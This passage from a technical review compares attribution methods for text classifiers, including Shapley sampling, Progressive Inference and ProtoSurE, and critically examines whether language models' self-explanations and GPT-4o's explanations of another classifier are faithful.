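The results also depend on the verbalizer. On AG's News with one label word per class, relevance propagation beat PromptExplainer on the activation test by 70.7 to 69.6. PromptExplainer did best on both the activation and pruning tests with ten label words per class. Its pruning error fell from 0.442 with one word to 0.278 with ten, then rose to 0.345 with thirty, only 0.003 lower than the error of Chefer and colleagues' method.

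### How much the methods agree

Another way to compare methods is to measure whether they give similar scores to the same words. Harbecke and Alt did this with three fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers, whose accuracy was 90.2% on MNLI and 94.5% on SST-2. (For CoLA they report a different measure.) They calculated the correlation between OLM's scores and those of another method within each sentence, then averaged over all the sentences:

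| Method compared with OLM | MNLI | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Replacement with the unknown-word token | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Gradient times input | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.15 |

OLM-S is a more natural counterpart to the size of the gradient, because both measure how far the output could change but not in which direction. Their correlations were still only 0.29 to 0.37.

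These correlations don't show which method is wrong. It is also hard to judge whether 0.60 is low, because Harbecke and Alt don't report the correlation between deleting a word and replacing it with the unknown-word token, two methods that should agree closely.

Disagreement does limit how good two methods can both be. Suppose that each sentence had one correct list of scores. If two methods have a correlation of r with each other, the average of their correlations with the correct list can be at most

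√((1 + r) / 2)

On SST-2, the correlation between OLM and gradient times input is 0.02, which means they can both correlate with the correct relevance scores at 0.71 at most. They therefore cannot both be close to correct. Either one could be perfect, which would make the other nearly useless, but the correlation between them does not show which. For OLM and deletion on MNLI, the limit is 0.89.

Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because OLM estimates each score from 100 random replacements and a short sentence has only a few words from which to calculate a correlation. On CoLA, agreement is also low because deletion and BERT's replacements have opposite biases.

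There may also be no single correct list, since methods such as leave-one-out and relevance propagation measure different things.

### Shapley value sampling

Zhou and colleagues compared attention and Integrated Gradients with a method based on Shapley values. There are about 2.4 quintillion orders in which to reveal the tokens of a 20-token text, too many to average over, so Shapley value sampling draws m of them at random:

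aᵢ = (1/m) · Σₖ [f(Bₖᵢ with xᵢ) − f(Bₖᵢ)]

where Bₖᵢ is the text that shows only the tokens that come before xᵢ in the k-th order, with a filler in place of the others.

Shapley values handle repetition better than leave-one-out does. Suppose a classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.5 when neither "dull" nor "tedious" is visible, and 0.9 when at least one is. Leave-one-out scores both words at zero. Shapley values are computed by revealing the words in different orders. In each order, whichever of the two words is revealed first gets 0.4 and the other gets nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each word's average is 0.2, and the scores add up to the whole change of 0.4.

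With 100 orders, explaining a 20-token text takes about 2,000 runs of the classifier, compared with 21 for leave-one-out. Most of these runs use texts with many gaps, which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

### Prompting against fine-tuning

Zhou and colleagues used these methods to test whether prompted classifiers yield better explanations than fine-tuned ones. They used e-SNLI and a dataset of positive and negative tweets, both with the decisive words marked by annotators. They dropped neutral tweets because the annotators had mostly marked the whole text. They built the classifiers from two sizes of BERT and the large RoBERTa, and trained them on anywhere from eight examples to the full data (nearly 12,000 tweets or about 549,000 sentence pairs).

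The prompted classifiers came in three versions. One used a handwritten prompt and updated all the weights, another used the same prompt but updated only the biases, and the third used an automatically chosen prompt. The main results are averages over these versions and the three base models.

Plausibility was measured with average precision, which is high when the words that annotators marked rank near the top. A random ranking scored 0.436 on the tweets and 0.476 on e-SNLI. For the two smallest training sets, prompted classifiers gave significantly more plausible explanations than fine-tuned ones on both datasets (p < 0.001). The trend reversed as the training sets grew, but for the two largest sets the differences were not significant.

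Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompted classifiers learn the task from fewer examples. If so, the result is mainly about the classifiers, not their explanations. A network fine-tuned on eight tweets has probably learned little about sentiment, so a faithful explanation of it should highlight strange words. In that case, prompting produces a classifier that relies more on the words people would choose, but it doesn't improve the attribution method.

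The faithfulness test masked the highest-scored tokens first and measured how quickly the classifier's performance fell. With Shapley value sampling, explanations of fine-tuned classifiers were more faithful than those of prompted classifiers at every training size. With little training data, however, prompting produced more plausible explanations than fine-tuning.

But comparing faithfulness across classifiers is difficult. Performance may fall faster because the word ranking is better or because the classifier handles masked text less well. The second might well be true of fine-tuned classifiers, since they no longer have the pretrained head and aren't normally fine-tuned on text containing [MASK]. Zhou and colleagues report each result relative to the fall caused by masking the words that people marked, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

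Shapley value sampling was significantly more plausible and more faithful than attention or Integrated Gradients. Its faithfulness did not differ significantly from that of the human highlights. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that the two are comparable, although a non-significant difference is not necessarily zero. The finding does suggest that the classifiers relied on many of the words that people marked, which might not be true of a classifier that relies on a spurious cue such as "Spielberg".

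In the 20 explanations read per dataset for each method, Integrated Gradients tended to give function words negative scores, and attention sometimes concentrated on a single token that seemed to hold information about the whole sentence.

A small additional test used Vicuna, a chat model from 2023 that its developers based on Llama. It classified 100 texts from each dataset after reading eight labelled examples in its prompt. The comparison was with a prompted RoBERTa classifier trained on eight examples, in which only the biases changed:

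| Dataset and model | Plausibility (higher is better): attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling | Faithfulness (lower is better): attention | Integrated Gradients | Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, RoBERTa | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Tweets, Vicuna | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| e-SNLI, RoBERTa | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
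| e-SNLI, Vicuna | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

Shapley value sampling was best in all four comparisons for Vicuna, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that their findings seem to carry over to large generative models. But it was best in none of the four for RoBERTa, which is inconsistent with their claim that it "consistently outperforms" the other methods. Many of the differences between methods are only 0.01 or 0.02, too small to mean much with 100 texts.

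Another problem with Vicuna was that, unlike a classifier with a fixed set of outputs, it could reply with something other than a class name. When it did, the researchers explained the first token of its reply, so the resulting scores may have little to do with the classification.

### Classifiers built on larger generative models

Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Progressive Inference*, compared a wider range of methods on classifiers that were fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 and Llama 2. In these models, a token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it, and the classification layer normally reads the last position. Applying the layer at every position shows how the class score develops as the text goes on. Their single-pass method uses the change at each token as its attribution score:

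aᵢ = zᵢ(c) − zᵢ₋₁(c)

where zᵢ(c) is the raw score for class c after the first i tokens. This closely resembles the forward version of TDD. However, it tracks the class score throughout, whereas TDD's forward version predicts a different next word at each position.

The method needs only the run that produced the classification, but its scores depend heavily on word order. If the score for "negative" hardly changes over "No reason to" and then jumps at "watch", the method gives "watch" nearly all the credit, even though the negative meaning also depends on "No".

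The multi-pass method reduces this dependence by hiding random words and running the model again. If a text has six words and the second is hidden, one run gives predictions for five sets of words: the first word alone, the first and third, the first, third and fourth, and so on. After many runs, the method fits a linear model to the predictions, much as LIME does, but weights them so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values. This way of estimating Shapley values is called Kernel SHAP, and its usual form gets a prediction for only one set of words from each run.

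The sets from one run overlap, so Kariyappa and colleagues also solve an optimization problem to decide which words to hide. Compared with a simpler sampling rule, the optimization changed the activation results by only about 0.01 at most, and it made them slightly worse on two of the seven datasets.

They tested 500 texts from each dataset, using an activation test and an inverse version that restores the lowest-scored words first. The inverse test goes through the same texts as a deletion test, in reverse order. Together the two tests therefore cover more than the pair in the PromptExplainer experiments. The IMDB scores are for whole sentences and the others for words:

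| Method | Activation (higher is better): IMDB, GPT-2 | SST-2, GPT-2 | AG's News, Llama 2 | Inverse activation (lower is better): IMDB, GPT-2 | SST-2, GPT-2 | AG's News, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.855 | 0.756 | 0.763 | 0.863 | 0.735 | 0.758 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.873 | 0.754 | 0.855 | 0.839 | 0.763 | 0.620 |
| Chefer and colleagues, gradient version | 0.916 | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.761 | 0.603 | 0.688 |
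| Relevance propagation | 0.901 | 0.826 | 0.776 | 0.795 | 0.651 | 0.698 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.900 | 0.877 | 0.755 | 0.815 | 0.582 | 0.779 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.778 | 0.688 | 0.533 | 0.734 |
| Progressive Inference, single pass | 0.951 | 0.840 | 0.817 | 0.698 | 0.653 | 0.692 |
| Progressive Inference, multi-pass | 0.970 | 0.946 | 0.867 | 0.613 | 0.431 | 0.596 |

A random order reaches 0.855 on IMDB. This score comes from a different classifier than the one in the PromptExplainer experiments, so it doesn't apply to them, but it shows that an activation result of about 85% means little without a baseline.

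The multi-pass method came first on all seven datasets in both tests. On AG's News, it beat last-layer attention by only 0.012 in the activation test, which is less than the margins of error of about 0.02. Kariyappa and colleagues report a reduction of up to 57.5% in the inverse test compared with the best earlier method. That figure seems to come from dividing 0.337 by 0.214, their results for a dataset of emotions in tweets, but the reduction from 0.337 to 0.214 is 36.5%.

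In the comparison with Kernel SHAP, both methods get two runs per word or sentence scored. That is very few for Kernel SHAP, which has to estimate one coefficient per word from about two measurements per word. The multi-pass method gets many more measurements from the same runs. This reduces the computation users need, but it doesn't show that Kernel SHAP would do worse with more runs. Both methods hide words, as the tests do, which gives them an advantage over gradients and relevance propagation.

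On SST-2, Integrated Gradients clearly beat a random order and last-layer attention did not. On AG's News, where the classifier was Llama 2, last-layer attention beat a random order and Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than one in both tests. In the inverse test for the other Llama 2 classifier, which sorts financial tweets, Integrated Gradients and a random order both scored 0.761. Both the datasets and the models differ, so it isn't clear which is responsible. A method that works on one classifier can be no better than a random order on another, so a developer would need to test it on the classifier they want to explain.

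*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) describes ProtoSurE, which instead trains a second, simpler classifier to imitate the first. It turns each sentence into a vector and compares it with a set of prototypes, which are vectors that stand for typical sentences. It then multiplies each similarity by the prototype's weight for a class and adds the result to that class's score. In the paper's example, "The room was spotless and the bed was extremely comfortable" has a similarity of 0.92 to a prototype about cleanliness, whose weight for "positive" is 0.95, so this match adds 0.87 to the "positive" score.

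These contributions describe the second classifier exactly, but they explain the original model only as far as the two work alike. ProtoSurE chose the same class as the original for 98.6% of the hotel reviews classified by Qwen2.5 7B, but for only 70.2% of the DBpedia entries classified by Llama 3.2 3B. For the other DBpedia entries, about 30%, it explains a class that the original model did not choose.

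Wei and colleagues compared ProtoSurE with four attribution methods on twelve combinations of three open models and four datasets. The table gives the averages. One of the four methods, DeepLIFT, is related to relevance propagation and uses differences from a baseline input. Deletion correlation measures how well the ranking of the sentences matches the effect of deleting them.

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Deletion correlation (higher is better) |
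|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.128 | 0.162 | 0.056 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.151 | 0.068 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.130 | 0.151 | 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.114 | 0.166 | 0.017 |
| ProtoSurE | 0.175 | 0.130 | 0.100 |

The paper reports a comprehensiveness of 0.192 for ProtoSurE, but the twelve results next to that figure average 0.175. It also claims that ProtoSurE is the most faithful method on all seven measures, although leave-one-out has a slightly better average rank on deletion correlation (1.83 against 1.92).

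All the deletion correlations are close to zero, which is strange for leave-one-out because it scores text by deleting it. The likely reason is that Wei and colleagues scored single tokens and then combined the scores for each sentence. Deleting one token at a time may barely change the output even if deleting the whole sentence would change the class. The comparison doesn't include deleting one sentence at a time, which takes few runs and would presumably do very well on this measure. It therefore mostly shows that methods for scoring tokens are poor at ranking sentences.

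ProtoSurE's training also uses attribution scores that Chefer and colleagues' method extracts from the original model. That method is not among the four compared, so it is unclear whether ProtoSurE's explanations are better than the ones it was trained with. Leaving these scores out lowered ProtoSurE's agreement with the original models by only 0.6 to 0.8 points on average, but agreement on the class does not measure how good the explanations are.

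Wei and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini, a commercial model whose weights are not public, on the hotel reviews. ProtoSurE again came first on every faithfulness measure, but its comprehensiveness was only 0.005, so removing the sentences it picked out had almost no effect on the output. GPT-4o mini's own explanation of its decision came second on comprehensiveness, with 0.004, while SHAP and leave-one-out scored −0.020 and −0.018.

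## Can a language model be asked which words decided the class?

Asking a chat model why it chose a class takes one more prompt and no access to its weights. A user can also ask a language model to explain a different classifier, such as a fine-tuned BERT. These are separate problems because the language model has different information in each.

The prompt for asking a model about its own classification can be very simple. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used one that begins "List the most important words for determining the sentiment of the following paragraph" and adds that nobody should be able to determine the sentiment without these words. For "No reason to watch it." the model might return "No, reason". A program then looks up the listed words in the text to determine whether each token is in the explanation.

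In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score every word and punctuation mark from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), and to give a class and a confidence between 0 and 1. For "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education.", ChatGPT returned 0.5 for "Offers" and "rare", 0.75 for "entertainment" and "education", and 0 for everything else. These numbers can be used directly as attribution scores.

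A prompt about another classifier has to include some information about how that classifier behaves. A minimal version, with invented figures, might be:

"A classifier gives a six-token text a probability of 0.88 for negative. The probability is 0.30 with token 1 masked and 0.87 with token 5 masked. Give each token an importance between −1 and 1."

If a token's importance means the fall in probability when it is left out, the correct answer includes 0.58 for token 1 and 0.01 for token 5. The language model only has to subtract probabilities to get these leave-one-out scores.

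### Why a fluent answer need not be faithful

A self-explanation is a new prediction. If x is the text, y the class and q the request for an explanation, the model first chooses a class using

P(y | x)

and then generates an explanation e using

P(e | x, y, q)

Unlike leave-one-out, generating the answer e does not require classifying the text again with a word removed, so the words named in e may not have affected the class.

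A language model can produce a sensible list of words just from having learned how people write about reviews. Even if the model relied on the name to classify "A wonderful film by Spielberg", its most probable answer would still be "wonderful", because that is what people would say.

In principle, a model could explain its own classification better than an outsider could, because the same weights produce both outputs and, within one conversation, the attention layers can draw on the vectors from the classification while generating the explanation. But Madsen and colleagues note that a self-explanation can also be right without using this internal information. If a model both classifies and explains much as people do, its explanations will usually match its behaviour. The match should then be worst where the model departs from human judgement, which is where a developer most needs an explanation.

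In one experiment, Huang and colleagues gave ChatGPT three example reviews with word scores based on their own intuitions, including 0.825 for "great" and 0.033 for "the". In the next review, ChatGPT gave "great" 0.825 and every "the" 0.033. It had copied these scores from the prompt, so they can hardly describe how it classified the new review.

### Early tests

Huang and colleagues compared ChatGPT's scores with leave-one-out and LIME on 100 sentences from SST. One prompt asked for the scores before the class, and the other asked for the class first. These are the results on two of their five measures:

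| Method | Comprehensiveness, scores first (higher is better) | Sufficiency, scores first (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, class first | Sufficiency, class first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Self-explanation | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

The self-explanations did about as well as LIME, which needed an average of 183 altered sentences and 20 minutes per explanation. But the methods differed greatly in which words they identified as important.

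The tests may have been too coarse to separate good explanations from bad ones. The researchers could not see ChatGPT's probabilities, so they used the confidence it wrote in its answer, usually a round number that changed little when they removed words. Leave-one-out scores were zero for 83% of words with the scores-first prompt and 55% with the class-first prompt. In "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", removing "greatest" lowered the confidence only from 0.9 to 0.8. Several steps later, removing "One" lowered it from 0.8 to 0.5.

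The self-explanations were also coarse. The average sentence had 18 words but only 2.7 distinct scores with the scores-first prompt and 5.7 with the class-first prompt. The order of the scores and the class could also change the explanation completely. In a review that praises a film's "wonderful portrait of a conflicted soldier", "conflicted" scored −0.5 when the scores came first and 0.8 when the class came first.

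Huang and colleagues treat the two prompts as two different classifiers, since everything in the prompt can affect the output. This is reasonable, but it means asking for an explanation can change the classification being explained. ChatGPT classified 92% of the sentences correctly when it only had to give a class, 88% when it also had to give scores afterwards, and 85% when the scores came first.

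Madsen and colleagues avoided written confidences by using a self-consistency check, which needs only the model's answers:

1. Ask the model to classify the text, and allow "unknown" as an answer.
2. In a separate session, ask it to list the important words.
3. Replace each listed word with "[REDACTED]".
4. Start a fresh session and classify the redacted text with the prompt from step 1.
5. Count the explanation as faithful if the model can no longer determine the class.

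If the model lists "No" and "reason" for the example review, the redacted text is "[REDACTED] [REDACTED] to watch it." The explanation passes if the model now answers "unknown" and fails if it still answers "negative". The model must classify the redacted text in a fresh session because the earlier conversation could suggest the expected answer.

They applied the check to five open models on film reviews, two question-answering datasets and one natural language inference dataset, using only texts the model classified correctly. The results varied widely. Word lists from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 were faithful on the inference task and on a simple synthetic question-answering task, but not on film reviews, where the much smaller Mistral 7B far outperformed every other model. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not generally trust self-explanations.

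The wording of the prompts made little difference for the large Llama 2, including whether they asked what "you" or "a human" would classify the sentiment as. A model that could use knowledge of itself might have done better with "you", so this result fits the view that Llama 2 mostly drew on human judgements. The evidence is weak, though, because the model may not have treated the two requests differently.

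The check has weaknesses. A model that redacts the whole text will always pass, although Madsen and colleagues did not see this happen. The result also depends on how readily a model answers "unknown". If it does so whenever it sees a few redactions, it will pass even when its list of words is bad. If it keeps guessing, it will fail even with a good list. Redacting the same number of random words would help tell these cases apart.

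A counterfactual self-explanation, in which the model edits a text until its class should change, can pass a faithfulness check while giving almost no information about which words decided the original class. Madsen and colleagues asked Llama 2 to make a complaint about a film on Ned Kelly positive with as few edits as possible. Llama 2 instead wrote a new, enthusiastic review. A fresh session classified this review as positive, so the check counted the explanation as faithful.

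### Training a model to name the right words

If self-explanations are unreliable because nothing trains them to match the classification, one remedy is to supply that training. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this with two sizes of Tulu 2, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. They had no true explanations to train on, so they constructed likely ones:

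1. Let the model classify a text, and score each word by leave-one-out, with "[REDACTED]" as the filler.
2. Take the highest-scored word as the correct answer to the question of which single word mattered most.
3. Train the model on 50,000 such answers, mixed with 10,000 of its original instruction-tuning examples so that it does not forget other skills.

They then tested the model on about 5,000 new texts per task. An explanation passed if redacting the named word changed the class. The table also includes the accuracy of the classifications themselves:

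| Model and task | Explanations that passed, before training | After training | Accuracy, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 2 7B, sentiment of tweets | 12.0% | 30.0% | 73.7% | 80.4% |
| Tulu 2 7B, SNLI | 19.9% | 45.7% | 76.0% | 68.5% |
| Tulu 2 7B, AG's News titles | 24.8% | 19.9% | 75.0% | 53.2% |
| Tulu 2 13B, sentiment of tweets | 14.0% | 25.5% | 71.2% | 78.8% |
| Tulu 2 13B, SNLI | 17.7% | 29.9% | 81.4% | 65.3% |
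| Tulu 2 13B, AG's News titles | 18.5% | 28.1% | 81.5% | 59.7% |

Five of the six pass rates rose. Training on correct class labels instead of explanations did not produce comparable gains, so the improvement came from the explanations.

A pass rate of 30% is close to the best possible result for the tweets. With two classes, a redaction changes the label when it lowers the probability of the original class below one half. If any single word can do this, the highest-scored word can, so the constructed answers set an upper limit. On a sample of 1,000 tweets, they passed 34% of the time for the 7B model and 30% for the 13B model, so no one-word explanation could have passed for about two-thirds of the tweets. The limit may have shifted during training, since the classifier also changed.

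Doi and colleagues' own figures show that both models lost about 22 percentage points of classification accuracy on AG's News, although they report no significant drop. The loss matters because a less stable classifier may change its answer whichever word is redacted, so the pass rate could rise even if the model had become no better at choosing words. The result for tweets is more convincing, because accuracy rose there.

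Some of what the models learned carried over to new conditions. When the 13B model could list any number of words, its pass rate on tweets rose from 23% before training to 44% after. Training it on tweets also raised its pass rate by 7 points on SNLI and 4 points on AG's News. Doi and colleagues found improvements across styles of explanation as well. For example, training a model to name words made it better at editing a text to change its class. But they excluded answers that broke the instructions, and in some styles these were the great majority. Only 529 of the 7B model's 5,000 edited tweets followed the instructions before training, compared with 4,215 after training for that style. The pass rates before and after training in such styles therefore come from very different sets of tweets. This is much less of a problem for the word lists, since nearly all of them followed the instructions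 both times.

A model trained this way has learned to estimate leave-one-out scores without running the extra classifications. This is useful, but its explanations have the same limits as the leave-one-out method, such as trouble with repetitive texts. The test also uses the same redactions as the training. A separate network could presumably learn to predict the same words from the same examples. The experiments do not include such a network, so the improvement does not show that the model gained any access to its own workings.

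### Explanations in sentences

Most people who ask a chat model for a reason get sentences instead of a list, and sentences are harder to turn into scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) applies an attribution method twice, scoring the words of a question first by their effect on the probability of the model's answer and then by their effect on the probability of the explanation. The two rankings should agree if the explanation depends on the same evidence as the answer.

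Agreement is measured by the Spearman rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 · Σᵢ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of words and dᵢ the difference between the two ranks of word i. If four words are ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 for the answer and 2, 1, 3, 4 for the explanation, ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

For two Llama 3 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, the models' explanations had an average correlation of 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a version of Integrated Gradients. Explanations of the same answer also varied widely. On one dataset, the worst of five samples averaged 0.05 and the best 0.32. Correct answers had no better explanations than incorrect ones, so a user cannot take a correct answer as a sign that the explanation is faithful.

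Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the best of the five explanations to the worst, using direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of one output relative to another. They report that agreement improved without a loss of accuracy, and that the improvement carried over to other datasets but not from one attribution method to the other. A model trained to agree with LIME had therefore learned something specific to LIME, which makes it hard to claim that its explanations had moved closer to what decided the answer. The measure also ignores what an explanation states, so it can't show whether an explanation mentions the words it depends on.

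Compressing a model can change its explanations too. Deployed systems commonly use quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits. Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, compared the written explanations and counterfactual edits from six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with those from quantized versions of the same models. Faithfulness fell by at most 3.9% and automatic measures of quality by at most 4.4%. In a study with 48 participants, ratings of trustworthiness and coherence fell by up to 8.5%.

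The full version of Qwen2.5 7B produced edits that changed its own classification of AG's News articles 35.4% of the time. Quantized versions ranged from 31.2% to 42.0%, and several did better than the full version. Quantization seems a smaller problem than the full version's failure to change the class with roughly two out of three edits.

*Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (Patil, 2025) instead compares a model's explanations with evidence from outside the model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 classified about 102,000 texts and explained its classifications. The texts included 25,000 film reviews, and it classified 96.5% of these correctly. Patil also trained linear classifiers on word counts weighted by rarity, took the three, five or seven words in each text that contributed most for and against the class, and checked which of them DeepSeek-R1 mentioned.

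DeepSeek-R1's explanations mentioned more of the supporting words when its classification was correct and more of the opposing words when it was wrong. Patil takes this as a sign that the explanations reflect evidence in the text rather than being invented afterwards. But in his experiments, supporting words are those that support the class chosen by the linear classifier. If that classifier is right and DeepSeek-R1 is wrong, any explanation for DeepSeek-R1's class will tend to mention words that count as opposing, so invented explanations would produce the same pattern.

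Patil acknowledges that the comparison does not measure faithfulness to DeepSeek-R1. A check on AG's News suggests how much the two models may differ. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 84.8% after removing the linear classifier's top supporting words and 85.4% after removing random words, so losing the supporting words apparently made little difference. Removing the opposing words raised accuracy to 87.7%, so those words did influence DeepSeek-R1.

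These results come from models released by early 2025, and stronger models may well give different figures. A higher pass rate would not show whether a model has access to what influenced its own output or has become better at predicting it from the text.

### GPT-4o as the explainer of a medical classifier

A language model that explains another classifier can use only the prompt and what it has learned about language and the task, not self-knowledge. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, June 2026) reports a test of how well GPT-4o explains another classifier.

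The classifier was a fine-tuned BioLinkBERT, a relative of BERT for biomedical text, which judges whether a clinical study is methodologically rigorous. The researchers sampled 200 studies, with equal numbers from each range of predicted probability, to include many difficult cases. The classifier's accuracy was 70.5% on this sample, compared with 87.9% on its validation data.

GPT-4o had no access to the classifier's weights or internal vectors. It could call a function that masks chosen tokens, runs BioLinkBERT and returns the new class scores and probability. The procedure had five steps:

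1. GPT-4o receives the number of tokens and the classifier's output for the full text, and defines "importance".
2. It masks every token once, on its own.
3. In ten further rounds, it chooses 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask, based on the results so far.
4. It revises its definition of importance.
5. It assigns a score to each token, in batches of 20, with all the earlier results still in the prompt.

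One version of the prompt gave GPT-4o only the positions of the tokens. The other added the tokens themselves and the criteria human appraisers use to judge rigour, so GPT-4o could guess that words such as "randomized" would matter.

For comparison, the researchers used Integrated Gradients and a version of SHAP that saves time by scoring groups of tokens. They measured faithfulness with a deletion test that takes account of signs:

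A = [Σᵢ (f(x) − f(x⁺ᵢ)) + Σⱼ (f(x⁻ⱼ) − f(x))] / (K⁺ + K⁻)

Here f is the probability of "rigorous", x⁺ᵢ is the text with the i most positive tokens masked, and x⁻ⱼ is the text with the j most negative tokens masked. K⁺ and K⁻ are the numbers of positive and negative tokens. Masking positive tokens should lower the probability and masking negative ones should raise it, so higher values are better in every column:

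| Explainer | All tokens | Positive tokens only | Negative tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.222 | 0.277 | 0.037 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.225 | 0.326 | 0.026 |
| GPT-4o, positions only | 0.025 | 0.045 | −0.021 |
| GPT-4o, with tokens and criteria | 0.029 | 0.049 | −0.021 |

GPT-4o did far worse than both standard methods. Masking the tokens it scored as negative slightly lowered the probability, when it should have raised it. Reversing all of GPT-4o's signs made the overall results worse, so a simple mix-up of signs does not explain this. GPT-4o's scores also had almost no correlation with those of SHAP or Integrated Gradients (at most 0.03), which correlated with each other at 0.37. Both versions of GPT-4o treated "pilot" as evidence of rigour, contrary to the other methods and the appraisal criteria.

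The problem was not a lack of data, since GPT-4o had the results of some 500 to 700 maskings for an average text of about 400 tokens. SHAP needed only 86 maskings for a text of 512 tokens. GPT-4o was also the slowest method and cost about one US dollar per text.

Zhou, Saha and colleagues attribute the failure to GPT-4o's limited ability to combine numerical results, and one of their figures supports this more strongly than they point out. With both versions of the prompt, GPT-4o nearly always defined importance as the change in probability after masking, and both versions had the same step 2 result for every token. If GPT-4o had just subtracted these numbers, the two sets of scores should have been very similar apart from scaling. Their correlation was only 0.08, so most of the variation in the scores cannot come from the results they share.

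The study doesn't include a comparison with plain leave-one-out scores, which a few lines of code could have computed from the results of step 2. These scores might also have done badly, since masking one token out of 400 often changes very little. Without them, we can't tell how much of GPT-4o's low score comes from its choice of definition and how much from its failure to apply it. The study also used only one model and two prompts without worked examples, and the researchers don't claim that other prompts would fail.

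### What an outside explainer can know

An outside explainer can learn from masking results how a classifier's output responds to the changes tried so far. LIME and SHAP use the same kind of evidence. It does not show how the classifier computes its output, and the explainer has to infer the effect of untested combinations of changes.

Everything else the explainer contributes is background knowledge, such as the fact that randomized trials are usually more rigorous than pilot studies in the medical case. This knowledge describes how a sensible classifier would decide, which may differ from how the actual classifier decides. If BioLinkBERT had learned to rely on the year of publication, the appraisal criteria would suggest other reasons for its decisions, and only the masking results could reveal the fault.

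It would be better for the language model to leave the arithmetic to a program, as LIME-LLM does. Zhou, Saha and colleagues similarly suggest that a language model could decide which tokens SHAP should group together. For instance, it could recognize that the fragments of "double-blind" belong to one term, and SHAP would then measure the whole term's effect on the output. A poor grouping would make the explanation less informative, but every score would still be calculated from the classifier's outputs.
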